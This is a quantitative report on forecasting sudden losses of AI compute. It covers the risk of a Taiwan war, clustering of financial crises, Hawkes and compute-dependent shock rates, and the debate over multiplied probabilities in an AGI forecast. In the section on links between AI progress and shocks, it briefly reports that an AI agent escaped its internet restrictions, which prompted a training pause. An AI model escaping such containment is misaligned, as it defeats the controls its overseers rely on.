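Market prices may leave out the worst case, a war over Taiwan. Metrobank's *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say* reports that local fund managers see no way to hedge against a war, only against market falls caused by the fear of one. An option is worth little if the exchange closes or the seller cannot pay, so investors may not bother to buy protection against a war that would cause both.

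A limited literature search found no study that estimates the risk of a Taiwan war from options on chip companies. The closest work is Pindyck and Wang's estimate of disaster risk from US share prices. Their arrival rate comes from realized returns rather than option prices, so it does not include a risk premium. But it covers the whole US economy and cannot separate a war over Taiwan from other disasters.

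Even a perfect estimate of the risk of a share-price crash would not give the arrival rate of sudden drops in compute, because either can happen without the other. If investors stopped expecting AI to be profitable, chip shares could halve in a week while every installed chip kept running. A strike on data centres could destroy many chips and raise the share prices of the companies that sell replacements.

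Comparing the price of crash protection across companies could help isolate the Taiwan risk. If it rose for companies that depend on TSMC but not for chipmakers with factories elsewhere, fear of a conflict would be a more likely explanation than fear of an AI bust, which would hurt both groups. The comparison would not show how much production investors expect to lose or for how long.

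## The assumption that shocks are independent

A single arrival rate is enough for a jump-diffusion only if shocks are independent, which involves four separate assumptions. Merton's equation contains all four, and so does Kou's, because Kou changed only the distribution of jump sizes.

| Assumption | Form in the equation | Meaning for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks do not make later shocks likelier | N(t) is a Poisson process | A strike on one data centre does not raise the risk of another |
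| Sizes are unrelated to each other | Each J is a separate draw from one distribution | A second strike destroys as large a share, on average, as the first |
| Shocks are unrelated to ordinary fluctuations | N(t) and J are independent of W(t) | A crash is no likelier after a year of unusually fast growth |
| The rate does not depend on AI progress | λ is constant | The risk of war is the same at ten million H100-equivalents as at a billion |

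Independent shocks can cluster by chance, so a cluster does not disprove independence. Merton expected share prices to have "active" and "quiet" periods that come and go at random. If five shocks hit compute at random times in a century, there is a 67% chance that at least two come within five years of each other.

### Wars

In the 1940s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Under a constant rate, the gaps between starting dates should follow a geometric distribution, the whole-year version of the exponential distribution.

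The test on the gaps gave a p-value of 0.13, which means that a true constant-rate process would fit at least this badly about 13% of the time. Researchers who use this method usually reject a model at 0.1 or below, so the constant rate passed narrowly. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, also found no change in the rate of large conflicts since 1500.

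To test whether the sizes of wars are unrelated, Clauset kept the actual starting dates and repeatedly redrew the number of deaths at random from the historical record. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 had more than about 26,600 battle deaths, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period at least as peaceful, so this "long peace" may not reflect a real change. The test is weak, however, because large wars are rare. Clauset estimates that the long peace would have to last about another century to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

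Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, reached a different conclusion about the sizes of wars. They used an algorithm to find dates when the distribution of battle deaths changed, with a penalty for each extra date to keep noise from being counted as change. They found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950 (on either side of the world wars), and in 1994. Their analysis uses the order of wars but not the gaps between them, so it is evidence against unrelated sizes but provides little evidence about the arrival rate.

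Even a constant worldwide rate of war would not show that shocks to AI are independent, since most wars happen far from any chip factory. The relevant risk is conflict between a few particular states, and conflicts between the same two states do cluster. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) collected 2,369 intervals between successive conflicts in the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and displays of force as conflicts. Intervals between about 250 days and 55 years follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, and an exponential distribution fits much worse.

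Under that power law, a pair that has been at peace for one year has a 27% chance of another conflict in the following year, compared with 7% after ten years of peace. Both figures exclude pairs that never fought again. If the rate of conflict were constant, the two chances would be almost equal. But pooling pairs that fight often with pairs that rarely fight can produce the same pattern even if each pair has its own constant rate, so the pooled intervals alone do not prove that one conflict leads to the next.

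The preprint *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) also counts conflicts across all pairs of states together and divides the record into five eras. The timing then looks much closer to a Poisson process, but the estimated rate rises over time, probably partly because the number of states has grown. A forecaster can reasonably use a constant rate for wars in general over a few years, but should estimate the risk around Taiwan separately and update it after each confrontation.

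### Financial crises

The evidence against a constant rate is much stronger for financial crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It counted a crisis when bank shares fell more than 30% and many banks failed, or when lenders and depositors withdrew short-term funding in a panic. A crisis began in 4% of country-years.

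They then defined a "red zone" for business lending. A country is in it if business debt has risen by more than about 9% of GDP over three years and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation. These thresholds mark the top fifth of debt growth and the top third of share-price growth in the sample. A crisis followed within three years in 45% of cases, compared with about 7% in normal times. In a similar red zone for household debt and house prices, the figure was 37%.

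The annualized risk of a crisis is 0.20 after a business boom and 0.024 in normal times, an eightfold difference. After a boom, the risk also varies from year to year. The share of red-zone cases followed by a crisis is 13% within one year, 27% within two, 45% within three and 48% within four. For a country that has avoided a crisis so far, the chance is therefore 13% in the first year, 15% in the second, 25% in the third and 5% in the fourth. These figures come from only about 75 country-years, many of them consecutive years in the same country, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

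A run of unusually fast growth makes a bust more likely, which contradicts the assumption that shocks are unrelated to ordinary fluctuations. This link can also make the shortfall after a crash smaller. If compute is a third above trend when a crash permanently removes half of it, it falls to 67% of trend, compared with 50% if it had been on trend before the crash. A model that ignores the link would underestimate the chance of a crash after a boom but overestimate how far below trend the crash leaves compute.

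Crises also cluster across countries. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but a third of the countries in the sample were in the business-lending red zone. Taking those countries into account, Greenwood and colleagues calculated a 37% chance of a German crisis within three years, and one began in 2008. A compute model that drew financial shocks independently for the United States, Europe and Asia would therefore make a worldwide crisis far too unlikely.

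#### Whether the AI boom qualifies

AI companies are borrowing heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. Landymore's *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (2026) reports a similar concern at the International Monetary Fund about a fall in AI share prices.

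But $305 billion is only about 1% of US GDP. Three years of borrowing at that rate would add about 3% of GDP to business debt, a third of what the red zone requires. Loans, private credit and borrowing by data-centre operators would add more. So the 45% figure doesn't automatically apply to the AI boom. The figure is also for banking crises, and investors could stop funding AI without any bank failing.

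### Links between AI progress and shocks

AI progress could change the risk of war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of war risk because a country might attack a rival that was close to AGI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could also come earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. China's army may want to be ready by its centenary in 2027, Chinese leaders may expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken the country, and Xi Jinping is in his seventies. These risks depend on the date, not on the amount of compute, so a forecaster could model the rate of war as the sum of a rate that depends on the date and one that rises with AI capability.

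A war could also make further losses of compute more likely. The same post suggests that leaders might recognise the importance of advanced AI during a conflict and start attacking chip factories and data centres. If China disabled American factories, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. The sizes of these losses would be related too. Later strikes might do less damage because fewer factories would be left to destroy, unless the first strikes had also destroyed the defences.

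Pauses in training depend more directly on capability. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent escaped its internet restrictions, and a less capable agent might not have found a way out. More capable models could cause more pauses, although better containment could offset this. A serious incident might also lead several governments to restrict training at once.

A Hawkes process can represent shocks that trigger other shocks. Each one temporarily raises the arrival rate:

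λ(t) = λ₀ + the sum of a × exp(−b(t − tᵢ)) over all earlier shocks

Here λ₀ is the background rate, tᵢ is the date of an earlier shock, a is the immediate increase in the rate and b is the speed at which the increase fades. Each shock directly triggers a/b others on average. If a/b is below one, the long-run average rate is λ₀/(1 − a/b). If a/b is one or more, the average rate keeps growing.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) combines a jump-diffusion with a Hawkes process to study harm from AI agents in finance, using illustrative parameters. For the same long-run average rate of shocks, clustering makes bad periods rarer but worse. For compute, if the baseline rate λ₀ is 0.035 a year and each shock triggers 0.3 others on average, the long-run average is still 0.05 a year. With no recent shock, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 16%, compared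 with 22% for independent shocks. If triggered shocks arrive within a year, the chance of another shock in the year after the first is 28%, compared with 5% for independent shocks.

### The dispute over multiplied probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast of transformative AGI by 2043 depends on how its ten probabilities are related. Multiplying probabilities is valid even when the events are related, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. For example, the chance of avoiding both a war and a depression is the chance of avoiding the war multiplied by the chance of avoiding a depression given that the war is avoided.

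Critics argued that the five derailment probabilities were not properly conditional. The first five steps, such as cheap AGI and enough chips, had a combined chance of about 1%. If steps that unlikely do all happen by 2043, they probably happen just before the deadline. Little time would remain for a war or pandemic, so the chance of derailment should be far below the forecast's 62%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that derailments happen before transformative AGI and prevent it from arriving on time. The first five steps should therefore describe a world on course for transformative AGI, and the other five should cover the chance that something derails it. They also expected early AGI to appear well before AI became cheap and widespread enough to count as transformative.

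This answers the objection about timing, but a world on course for transformative AGI would differ from today's in other ways. One critic accepted a 30% risk of war derailing progress if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if the world was already expanding production on a massive scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on where factories are now.

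A second objection was that the forecast included extreme events that slow AI down but none that speed it up. The critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. Suppose each has a 5% chance of putting an otherwise late world back on schedule. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the forecast becomes:

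0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.142

The result is over 30 times the original 0.4%. Even with a 1% chance for each event, the result would be about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, that including them was reasonable, and that doing so would produce much higher numbers.

The critic also pointed out a weakness in this calculation. If the first five steps are so unlikely, a world that meets the deadline probably only just meets it, while one that misses it may do so by decades. It would then be much easier to delay AGI past the deadline than to bring it forward in time to meet it.

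Shared causes would also change the result. If the five derailment probabilities were estimated separately, with none conditional on the others, multiplying them would assume independence. The chance of avoiding all five would be 38% if they were independent, but as high as 70% if the smaller risks occurred only alongside the largest. When risks tend to occur together, it is more likely that none occurs, but also more likely that several occur at once.

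A jump-diffusion simulation avoids the timing problem because it gives each shock a date, but it is still biased towards delays. To remove that bias, it should represent a race or an investment boom as a period of higher drift, g, with its own probability.

### A rate that rises with compute

The simplest way to link risk to AI progress is to let the arrival rate depend on the compute stock:

λ(K) = λ₀ × (K/K₀)^θ

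K₀ is today's compute, λ₀ is today's shock rate, and θ controls how fast the risk rises with compute. At θ = 0, the model reduces to Merton's. If the risk doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, θ is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. This value is an illustrative assumption.

With λ₀ = 0.05 and growth of 2.5-fold a year, compute is 98 times larger after five years and the rate has risen to 0.20. The rate adds up to 0.54 over those years, so the chance of at least one shock is 1 − exp(−0.54), or 42%, compared with 22% at a constant rate. The chance of a shock is 6% in the first year and 16% in the fifth if none has occurred by then. If the rate rises by only half with each tenfold increase in compute, the five-year chance is 32%.

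The timing of shocks now matters, because halving compute lowers the shock rate λ by 19%, so an early loss makes later ones less likely. This is plausible if rivals attack because they fear a large compute stock, but less so if they fear capability, since trained models survive a loss of chips. If rivals fear capability, λ should depend on capability or on the highest level of compute reached so far.

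The formula also needs an upper limit. After 12 years of uninterrupted growth, compute would be about 60,000 times today's level and the formula would give about 1.4 shocks a year, enough for repeated halvings to cancel out growth completely. Long before that, the industry would probably have spread its data centres over more places and defended them better, reducing both the rate of shocks and the share of compute lost in each attack.

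Merton's mixture of normal distributions no longer works, because the number of shocks depends on the path of compute. The month-by-month simulation still works if the program recalculates λ(K) from the current compute stock each month.

Estimating θ from history would require many large losses at different levels of compute, and none has occurred. Conditional forecasts are a more realistic way to estimate it. Forecasters could estimate the risk of an attack on chip production in 2030 if compute is ten times today's level, and again if it is a hundred times. If the second estimate were twice the first, θ would be 0.30. The frequency of smaller events, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and new export controls, could provide a check on these forecasts, although it might rise without any change in the risk of a large loss.

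### A shock that hits chips and finance together

A war over Taiwan could stop chip deliveries and cause a stock-market crash in the same week. To represent this, let chips and finance each have their own Poisson process and add a third process whose shocks hit both:

chip shocks = N₁(t) + N₃(t)

finance shocks = N₂(t) + N₃(t)

Suppose shocks hit each input at a total rate of 0.05 per year. If all shocks are separate, chips and finance each have a 22% chance of at least one shock within five years, and the chance that both are hit is 0.22², or about 5%. If every shock is shared, the chance that both are hit is 22%.

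| Proportion of each input's shocks that are shared | At least one input hit within five years | Both inputs hit within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 5% |
| A quarter | 35% | 9% |
| Half | 31% | 13% |
| All | 22% | 22% |

When a single shock can hit both chips and finance, drops in compute are less likely overall but much more damaging, because the shock also prevents recovery. After compute halved, new deliveries would bring it back to 80% of trend within a year, but not if the same shock also permanently halved investment in new chips. Separate shocks rarely have this effect, because the chance of one hitting chips and another hitting finance within a year of each other is only about 2% over five years.

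AI financing could turn a local problem into a shared shock. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report on the Bank of England's findings, describes the borrowing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. If a chipmaker lends to a company that buys its chips, the buyer's bankruptcy would reduce both the demand for chips and the money available to make them.

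Shared software creates a similar risk. Nagaraj and Lee treat a faulty update as a shock to every AI agent built on the same model, and show that adding more agents does not remove the risk. The same applies to data centres. Suppose 100 equal sites each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the share of sites lost averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the sites fail only together, because of a shared fault, there is a 5% chance of losing all of them. Merton's assumption that investors can diversify away jump risk fails for the same reason.

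Fitting this model requires the rate of shocks to each input and the proportion of shocks that the inputs share. Loan records could show which lenders depend on the same AI companies, and share prices could show whether chipmakers, data-centre owners and their lenders have their largest falls on the same days. Share prices respond to sentiment as well as to real losses, so they would probably overstate the connection. It may be more useful to ask forecasters how likely the largest AI companies would be to halve their investment within a year if a war halted chip production in Taiwan. An answer of 50% would correspond to the third row of the table.
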